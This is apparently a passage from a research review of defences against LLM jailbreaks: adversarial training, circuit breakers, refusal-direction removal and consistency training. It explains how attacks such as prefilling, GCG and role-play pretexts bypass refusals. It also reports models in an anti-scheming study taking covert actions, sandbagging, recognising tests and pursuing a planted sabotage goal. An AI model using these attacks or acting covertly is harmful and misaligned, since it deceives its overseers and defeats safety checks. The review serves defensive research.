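The true rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues found false positives in their automatic judge. They repeated the analysis with the judge from *HarmBench*, which marked many more attacks as successful. With that judge, PAIR's success rate was 54.0% for the original model, 60.3% after refusal training and 9.3% after the full method. The estimated size of the threat depends on the judge, but the pattern was the same with both.

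The Llama-2 experiment can show how much LAT contributed, but the Llama-3 experiment can't, because it has no run with embedding-space training alone. Computation in this table is the number of passes through the model during fine-tuning, divided by the number for refusal training.

| Training of Llama-2-7B-chat | Computation | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
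| None | 0 | 17.7% | 27.7% | 16.8% | 97.6% |
| Refusal training | 1 | 12.2% | 10.6% | 21.0% | 93.6% |
| R2D2 | 6,558 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 0.7% | 93.8% |
| Refusal and embedding-space training | 9 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 94.4% |
| The same with targeted LAT | 9 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 96.2% |

R2D2 used more than 700 times as much computation as the method with LAT and did no better against any of these three attacks. The same method without LAT already achieved most of the improvement over refusal training. Adding LAT brought further gains against PAIR and prefilling, but they were smaller than the uncertainty across three training runs. The gain against PAIR was larger when scored with the *HarmBench* judge, with the attack's success rate falling from 17.7% to 5.0%. The case for attacking latent states instead of embeddings is therefore weaker than the headline comparison suggests, at least for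 jailbreaks.

All of these models could still be broken. Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their own Llama-3 model by posing as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a history lesson and wanted to know how to make one.

### Redirecting harmful states

R2D2 and LAT both use an attacker that tries to make the model fail. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train without an attacker in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that many prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but that the model has to pass through similar latent states to write it. If training disrupts those states, it shouldn't matter which prompt led to them.

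The method, called representation rerouting, trains a model on a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones. For each harmful text, it compares the model's latent state with that of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original state is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the loss is 0.96. Rotating the new state to (−4, 3) reduces the loss to 0. Negative similarities also count as 0, so this loss doesn't push the states past a right angle. For harmless texts, a second loss penalises any distance between the new state and the original.

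Training starts with all the weight on the loss for harmful texts and ends with the two losses weighted equally. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request would mostly produce the states associated with refusing, so Zou and colleagues removed the request and trained on the harmful answer alone. They also added refusals to the harmless set so that the model would keep refusing.

A model that starts on a harmful answer tends to become incoherent rather than refuse, because it no longer has the internal states it needs to continue. Zou and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B against attacks that were not used in training.

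| Test | Refusal-trained Mistral | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP (transferred from another model) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |

R2D2 started from a different version of Mistral, so the comparison isn't exact. But R2D2 clearly did best against GCG, the attack it trained on, and gave little protection against PAIR or TAP. Circuit breakers worked fairly evenly across attacks, but they raised refusals of ordinary user requests from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B.

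Circuit breakers carried over less well to other harms. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model did well on its own category, but its protection against the others depended on how close they were to its training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Developers using this method don't have to predict how someone will ask for harmful output, but they still have to decide which outputs count as harmful and collect examples of them.

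Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train a small classifier that monitors the latent states and stops the answer when it detects harm. On Mistral, this reduced the average attack success rate across five tests from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having examples that show what harmful states look like, regardless of how the developer uses them. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because none of the attacks tried to evade it.

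Cygnet, the model that Casper described as giving Molotov cocktail instructions after about a day, combines circuit breakers with other controls on latent states. In Zou and colleagues' tests, its rate of harmful responses was 0% in nine of ten conditions. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models with a modified embedding-space attack. A low rate on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

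### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Targeted training can also fail on the harm it names. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced many such failures to the opening words of the answer. Llama-2-7B-chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers forced the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

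Safety training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.0009. But an attacker who supplies the first token still gets the rest with a probability of 0.9.

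Real models come close to this. Qi and colleagues found that the predictions of safety-trained models differed greatly from those of their base versions over the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much less afterwards. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. GCG exploits the same weakness by searching for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing.

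Standard training data does nothing to prevent this. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a bomb recipe and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, where developers score answers that the model itself writes, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the scores don't train it to recover from one.

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 cases that each pair a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. The model learned to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

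| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against a reference model, a measure of usefulness, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Shallow refusals therefore look more like a fault in the usual training data than a limit of targeted training. But GCG still worked about a fifth of the time, so the opening words can't fully explain why attacks succeed.

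Another part of the explanation is that fine-tuning tends to suppress knowledge instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The model must already have had the knowledge, because six updates are far too few to teach it this much about crime. Deepening refusals with recovery examples helped only partly, since the model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

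A model also retains information about harm while it writes a harmful answer. Partway through an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's latent states at that point. These states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly as the answers got longer. The model therefore has the information it would need to stop, but its usual training doesn't make it use this information.

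*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow. It proposes that the model assess the request and record a decision before answering, so that safety no longer depends on a fragile opening phrase.

### Training against covert actions

Jailbreaks come from users, but a model may also misbehave without being asked to. In a September 2025 study of one such case, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The study used them as a measurable stand-in for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

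Deliberative alignment trains a model to read a short set of written rules that name the harm, and to reason about them before it acts. One rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, another requires the model to report violations, and another requires it to assume a violation when it is unsure. The hope was that a model that reasons from general principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations.

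Training used a narrow set of situations that tempted the model to break rules secretly. Other researchers independently built the tests, 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating on tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. That is strong transfer from a narrow training set, although a few serious failures remained. In some, the model reasoned about the rules and broke them anyway. In rare cases, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the rules.

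The effect was weaker in conversations that resembled ordinary use. On an internal OpenAI test based on realistic chats, deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between a thirtyfold reduction in artificial situations and a twofold one in realistic chats suggests that the artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit.

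One likely reason is that the models sometimes recognised the tests. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), o3 explicitly reasoned about being tested in 2.3% of samples before the training and 4.5% afterwards. For o4-mini, the figure rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers edited o3's written reasoning to add the idea that the situation was a test, covert actions became less common. Removing that idea made them more common.

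For o3, stated suspicion of being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so the suspicion probably explains only a little of the improvement. For o4-mini, it rose by 4.6 points while covert actions fell by 8.4, so it could explain much more. Models might also recognise a test without saying so in their reasoning, which the researchers could not count. Training against covert actions isn't the only cause of this awareness, since the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities.

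Apollo Research also tested anti-scheming training on a model that already had a hidden goal. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly aim to sabotage its successor, which also made it more likely to act covertly in unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training then suppressed most of this behaviour, but further red-teaming found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue the hidden goal. In another test, the researchers followed anti-scheming training with more training on capabilities such as coding. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the model became slightly more inclined to treat the rules as optional.

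Later work strengthens the doubt about motives. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the kind of reinforcement learning used for production models makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Such a model could pass a test for a named harm because it recognises what the test rewards, then behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

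## Does it help to tell the simulated attacker what harm to aim for?

The attacker in targeted LAT aims for a harmful answer, while the attacker in untargeted LAT only tries to prevent the desired answer. A developer can test which version produces the safer model by keeping the same harmful requests and refusals and changing only the attacker's goal.

A toy example shows why the goal might matter. A language model gives each possible output a score called a logit, and the output's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request by refusing, complying or writing gibberish, with logits of 2, 0 and 0. The attacker can add 3 to the logit for gibberish or 2 to the logit for complying, on the assumption that the model is easier to confuse than to jailbreak.

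| Attack | Refuses | Complies | Writes gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Add 3 to gibberish | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Add 2 to complying | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

An untargeted attacker pushes the model toward gibberish, because that makes refusal least likely, while a targeted attacker pushes it toward compliance. Training on the refusal then lowers the logit of each unwanted output in proportion to its probability under the attack. The downward push on the compliance logit is therefore 0.47 under the targeted attack but only 0.04 under the untargeted one, less than the 0.11 with no attack. Untargeted training mostly trains the model to recover from gibberish and does little to reduce compliance.

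Untargeted training isn't useless in this example, since every update also raises the logit for refusing, and that helps against both attacks.

### Changing only the attacker's goal

Sheshadri and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama-3-8B. Both versions of LAT in the table also include refusal training and embedding-space training, and both use the same amount of computation. All figures except those in the last row are attack success rates.

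| Test | Refusal training alone | With untargeted LAT | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GCG | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe untargeted LAT as comparable to or slightly worse than targeted LAT against most attacks, and much worse against prefilling and GCG. This slightly understates the gap, since PAIR succeeded three times as often against the untargeted version. But the untargeted version kept almost all of the model's accuracy on exam questions, while the targeted version lost more than two percentage points.

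Untargeted LAT also did worse than refusal training alone on two of the five attacks. Prefilling succeeded almost three times as often and GCG almost twice as often. The prefilling gap is far larger than the variation between the three training runs, so it probably isn't noise.

The toy example predicts that targeted training will do better, but it doesn't predict that untargeted training will do harm. One possible explanation is that a real network has no single logit for refusing that an update can raise everywhere, so what the model learns about refusing from a garbled state may not carry over to a state in which it has started to comply. Prefilling puts the model straight into a complying state by writing the opening of a harmful answer, so this problem should show most under that attack. This is speculative, because Sheshadri and colleagues don't report what the model wrote under the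 untargeted perturbations.

The comparison may also understate the value of giving the attacker a target. Embedding-space training normally has its own attacker that aims for a harmful answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe changing only the latent attacker's goal. If the embedding attacker kept its target, the "untargeted" model was still trained against one targeted attacker.

### Removing the direction associated with refusal

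An attacker can also push a model towards compliance without being given a harmful answer to aim for. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the latent states. Removing this direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, turned this finding into a training method called ReFAT. At each layer, they average the latent states for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction r. They then remove the part of a latent state h that lies along it:

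h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The refusal direction is then (4, 0), and removing it from the state (6, 2) leaves (0, 2). The model learns to refuse harmful requests with this part of its latent states missing in some of the training passes. Because the direction moves as the weights change, Yu and colleagues recompute it every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

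There is good evidence that real jailbreaks work similarly. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of successful attack, including GCG, PAIR and human-written prompts, and found that all of them shifted the latent states in roughly the opposite direction to r. When the researchers reset the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence for that is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length, and it ranked close to the most damaging when taken from the last few layers. Random directions are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search would have been a much harder test.

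The ReFAT paper compares ReFAT on Llama-3-8B with the targeted LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT and 20.7% against targeted LAT, but GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT and 9.1% against targeted LAT. ReFAT kept slightly more accuracy on MMLU and needed about a ninth as many passes through the model. The two models had different training data, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the simulated attacker doesn't need a harmful answer to aim for if it has another way to find the dangerous direction.

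A simulated attacker that pushes in only one direction can miss other failures. Some GCG prompts still broke the ReFAT model by making it answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from requests in a very different style, and they recommend using a more varied set of requests.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead vary where the attack happens. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, so the model has to recover its refusal from many points. They tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but this was unstable, so they fixed the direction in advance. They also start some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, much as Qi and colleagues did. They report that DeepRefusal cuts attack success rates by about 95%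 across four families of models. Because the method combines two kinds of training, we can't tell from that figure how much of the reduction came from removing the direction.

Neither method needs a harmful answer to find its perturbation, but the attacker still gets some knowledge of the harm, because someone has to sort requests into harmful and harmless before computing the difference between them.

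### Searching for many different failures

Chen and colleagues designed their target-free LAT to expose more kinds of failure than methods that use one perturbation at a time, such as targeted LAT and ReFAT. It searches for 64 perturbations at once and adds each one, v_k, which has length 1, to the latent states at layer 10 with strength λ:

h′₁₀(x) = h₁₀(x) + λv_k

The method then measures how far this moves the latent states at layer 20 and averages the movement over a batch of eight harmful requests. Call this average shift c_k. The attacker puts the 64 average shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix C and maximises its nuclear norm:

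‖C‖_* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_r

The σs are the singular values of C, which measure how strongly the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

Averaging favours perturbations that shift different requests in the same direction. If a perturbation moves two requests by (3, 0) each, the average shift has length 3. If it moves one by (3, 0) and the other by (−3, 0), the average shift is zero and the attacker gains nothing.

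The nuclear norm favours variety because the small step that increases it fastest adds the same amount to every positive singular value, so the weak directions grow proportionally more than the strong ones. Chen and colleagues track this with the effective rank, the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. With singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 16/10, or 1.6. Adding 1 to each gives 4 and 2, and the effective rank rises to 36/20, or 1.8. An attacker that maximised only the total size of C would not have this incentive to spread out across directions.

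None of this refers to harm, so it isn't obvious that the search should find harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked by recording what the model wrote at each step. The 64 perturbations began as random perpendicular directions with an effective rank of 55, but only 17% of the answers were harmful. After one update, the share rose to 30% while the effective rank dropped to 22. After nine updates, the effective rank was back up to 42 and 67% of the answers were harmful. This is probably because the model normally refuses these requests, so a large shift that affects all of them in the same way often stops it from refusing, and the request already describes something harmful to write.

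The resulting answers include role-play, code and replies in other languages, but they vary less than the 64 directions might suggest. Chen and colleagues grouped the answers to each request by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups. For harmful answers, the entropy averaged about 0.70, roughly what an even split between two kinds of answer would give.

### How target-free training compared

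Chen and colleagues trained three models with each method and tested them with seven attacks. They report average scores from StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful each answer is, rather than attack success rates. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. TAP extends PAIR by trying several rewrites of a request at once, and CodeChameleon disguises requests using encryption and code.

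| Test | Before training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.94 | 6.90 | 6.24 | 4.98 | 1.32 |
| TAP | 34.31 | 17.74 | 15.05 | 16.37 | 11.57 |
| Other languages | 15.78 | 6.42 | 5.88 | 5.61 | 3.66 |
| CodeChameleon | 23.34 | 19.87 | 18.94 | 20.16 | 6.33 |
| Over-refusal | 5.58% | 21.51% | 16.72% | 18.09% | 12.48% |

The CodeChameleon result is the most informative. Targeted LAT, ReFAT and DeepRefusal barely reduced the harm from this attack, although they all reduced the harm from attacks in other languages by more than half. Target-free LAT cut the CodeChameleon harm score by almost three quarters. During training, some of its perturbations had made the model answer harmful requests with code, so the model had been trained to refuse from a state similar to the one CodeChameleon produces.

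Target-free LAT did worse than other methods on some tests. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 7.48 (lower is better) against few-shot attacks, in which another language model writes new prompts after seeing a few examples. Targeted LAT scored 6.75, and distributional adversarial training, which trains on a more varied set of generated prompts, scored 6.84. On Mistral-7B, target-free LAT refused more harmless borderline requests than ReFAT or DeepRefusal did.

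The lower over-refusal on Qwen and Llama may have little to do with the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues also perturb the model while it answers harmless requests and train it to answer as the original model would. Sheshadri and colleagues compute their usefulness loss without perturbation, so they perturb the model's latent states only on harmful requests, and it could learn to treat the perturbation as a reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless borderline requests from OR-Bench and measured over-refusal on separate requests from the same collection.

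### Is it the variety that helps?

To find out what made target-free LAT work, Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one with no attacker, one with a single targeted perturbation, one with 512 target-free perturbations, and one with the 64 least similar of those 512. The targeted version was more robust than the one with no attacker, and both target-free versions were more robust still. The 64 perturbations worked as well as all 512.

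Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that variety matters more than the number of perturbations. The result shows that 64 varied perturbations are enough, but there was no version with 64 similar ones to test whether variety is necessary. In a separate test, increasing the number from 16 to 64 improved robustness a lot and going beyond 64 added little, so perhaps any 64 would have done about as well.

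The experiment also can't show whether removing the target helps, because the targeted version used only one perturbation, unlike the target-free versions. A fairer comparison would have given the targeted version 64 perturbations aimed at 64 different harmful answers, some written as code and some as role-play. No version had an attacker that simply pushed the model away from refusal, which is the kind that did badly for Sheshadri and colleagues.

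Variety alone isn't enough. The random perturbations at the start of the search were the most varied by effective rank, but they produced few harmful answers. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they changed the perturbation strength λ. Raising λ up to 15 made the answers more harmful and more varied, and the trained model more robust. Beyond 15, the answers became still more varied but less harmful, and the trained model became slightly easier to jailbreak and refused more harmless requests.

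### Why one attacker without a target failed and another succeeded

These results are consistent if training helps most when the attacker puts the model into many of the states that lead to harmful answers. An attacker that only pushes away from refusal can succeed by making the model incoherent, so training may never teach the model to refuse from a dangerous state. A harmful target ensures that the attacker finds at least one way to make the model comply. ReFAT finds one by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Target-free LAT finds several by searching widely, and about two thirds of what it finds is harmful.

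On this account, telling the attacker what harm to aim for helps mainly because it steers the attack away from gibberish. But the target can be too narrow. A model trained against an attacker that aims only for straightforward harmful answers may still fail when it answers in code.

This is the most plausible reading, but nobody has tested it directly. The two studies differ in more than their attackers' goals. Sheshadri and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each request, so the attacker can exploit quirks of a single prompt. Chen and colleagues use the same perturbations for a whole batch, which pushes the search towards mechanisms that many requests share, such as refusal. An untargeted attacker might do much better if it had to use one perturbation for eight requests. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to run targeted and untargeted attackers on the same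 model and data, each with shared and with separate perturbations.

These attackers may also all be limited in what they can find. Chen and colleagues point out that the attackers all add a vector to the latent states, which explores only straight lines around the states the model already occupies. Real jailbreaks may move the model along more complicated paths.

Both studies still used harmful requests and taught the model to refuse them. This matters most for whether generic robustness can replace targeted training. Target-free LAT drops only the harmful answers, which another language model can easily write. Its attacker still depends on the harmful requests, because it measures every shift on them. If a developer ran the same search on requests for recipes and holiday plans, it would still find large and varied shifts in the latent states, but there would be no refusal to break and little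 reason to expect bomb-making instructions.

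## Can a model be made safer by training it to agree with itself?

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal activations, whereas most jailbreaks add a pretext to the prompt, such as a chemistry teacher who needs a lesson plan or a character in a novel who has to build a bomb. Consistency training adds this kind of text to prompts and trains the model to respond as it already does to the prompt alone.

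This removes the search for a worst-case perturbation and the size limit ε. There is no meaningful way to measure the distance between a paragraph of role-play and a plain request, so the developer instead judges that the added text shouldn't change the answer. In a post about their work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be about saying the same thing across situations rather than always saying exactly the right thing.

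### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers "4". The developer saves that answer, adds a sentence such as "A math expert usually answers 5", and fine-tunes the model to write "4" after the longer prompt. If x is the clean prompt, x′ the wrapped prompt and y the saved answer, training minimises

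L_BCT = −Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t)

where y_t is the answer's t-th token, y_<t is everything before it, and θ is the current weights. This is the "toward" loss from refusal training, except that the model wrote y itself before training began.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its ability to follow them. The wrapped prompts all used one kind of hint, a user suggesting an answer, in 64 phrasings. They then measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt hinted at it. On question sets not used in training, this excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3. For a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, it fell only to 16, so most of the improvement came from the wrapping.

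The training also helped with hints it had not included, but unevenly. Across eight other kinds of bias, the average excess fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The model became much less likely to abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" (50% to 17%), but a bad argument placed in the prompt still misled it nearly as often as before (67 points to 59). When the training used a single phrasing of the hint instead of varied wrappers, the average reduction on the other biases was 20% rather than 37%.

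Some biases have no unbiased prompt whose answers the model can be trained to copy. GPT-3.5 often changed its judgment of which of two answers was better when they swapped places, and BCT barely helped, since two answers have to come in some order. BCT also didn't make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question. The model had learned to discount several kinds of misleading hint, which is useful but far short of general stability.

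### Matching the latent states

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on latent states. They first tried the idea without training, by recording the latent states of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on a clean question and writing them over its states on the wrapped version of the same question. The model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

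A deployed system can't do this, because it would need to know the clean version of every prompt. ACT instead trains the weights to produce the clean states from the wrapped prompt:

L_ACT = average over l and t of ‖h_θ,l,t(x′) − h₀,l,t(x)‖²

h_θ,l,t is the latent state at layer l and token t in the model being trained, and h₀,l,t is the corresponding state in the original model. If the clean state is (3, 4) and the wrapped state is (1, 3), the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Training changes only the wrapped state, because the clean state comes from the frozen original model.

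The two prompts differ in length, so the loss compares only the identical tokens at their ends. Irpan and colleagues tried matching every position, but training became unstable. If a jailbreak rewrites the request so that the two prompts end in different words, the overlap is only about six formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*). ACT then trains the model to produce the same activations at those tokens as it would after the plain request.

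ACT gets no training signal from prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. A language model's state at each token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so text added after the prompt doesn't change any state in the prompt, and the loss is already zero. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and two related methods were not viable against prefilling for this sort of reason. BCT eliminated the attack's effect on harmful requests in their tests.

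### Scoring fresh answers

The answers in BCT's training data all come from clean prompts, so nearly all of them start well and the model gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. Qi and colleagues found the same gap in ordinary refusal data. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* by training the model on answers it writes during training, a method they call OPCT.

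It uses two copies of the model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" whose weights change. The student receives the wrapped prompt and writes an answer. The teacher receives the clean prompt together with the student's answer, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The score for token t is

δ_t = log P_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t) − log P₀(y_t | x, y_<t)

where P_θ is the student's probability and P₀ the teacher's. A large positive score means that the student wrote something the teacher would probably not have written, and training makes that token less likely.

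Suppose the reply to a harmful request can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The student gives these openings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The score is 4.09 for "Sure" and −0.91 for "Sorry". The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 2.09. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls to zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match.

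The developer doesn't have to supply a written answer, but the method can't improve on the teacher's response to the clean prompt. A teacher with shallow refusals may also provide poor training targets once the student has begun to comply. Given the first lines of a harmful answer, the teacher may assign a fairly high probability to the next line, even though it would never have started that answer itself. Training would then mostly correct the student's opening words.

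### Sycophancy and jailbreaks on Gemini and Gemma

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two alternatives. One was fine-tuning on stale data, meaning answers written by an older model. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model's answer to the clean prompt more likely and its answer to the wrapped prompt less likely. To measure sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions and recorded how often each model resisted it.

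| Model | Before training | Stale data | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT and BCT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which started out the least sycophantic, BCT gained three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. DPO did best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

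Training Gemini to copy the stale answers, which came from GPT-3.5, reduced its accuracy on ordinary exam questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%. This is the best evidence for training a model on its own answers. This approach also lets a developer who changes the rules for clean prompts generate new training answers automatically instead of rewriting a dataset.

The jailbreak results are more mixed. This table shows how often attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts, then how often the model answered harmless but suspicious-looking requests from two other sets.

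| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Stale data | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over the two harmful sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the model answered only 75.5% of the harmless requests after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT and about 94% before training. Irpan and colleagues included no examples to discourage over-refusal, and they expect adding some would help. Milder BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also gave less protection.

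Training on stale data worked surprisingly well. The stale refusals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, and they improved safety slightly less than BCT did but also reduced helpfulness less. On Gemma 3 4B, training on stale refusals cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT cut it only to 33.7%, though the model trained on stale refusals also refused more harmless requests. Much of the protection seems to come from showing the model a jailbreak followed by a refusal, regardless of which model wrote the refusal.

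ACT did poorly on Gemini, but on Gemma 2 27B it cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% with no loss on the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also found signs that ACT and BCT change a model differently. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the latent states for clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Training Gemini with both losses at once gave about the same result as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

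The two methods also produce different styles of answer. When a jailbreak asked Gemini to play a cocky know-it-all and explain how to make a drug ingredient, the model refused flatly after BCT. After ACT, it stayed in character and boasted about how dangerous the process was, but didn't explain how to do it.

These tests mixed jailbreak types used in training with new ones, and the published rates combine the two. So the 2.9% figure can't show how well BCT would do against new types alone.

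### On-policy training and an attacker that learns

Han and colleagues first compared OPCT with BCT-style fine-tuning on sycophancy, using three models that reason before answering. On average, the untrained models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and OPCT to 8.1%. The models would have made some of these mistakes anyway. Subtracting the rate at which each model gave the same wrong answer when the user did not suggest it lowers the averages to 9.7%, 5.5% and 2.4%, which makes OPCT's advantage clearer.

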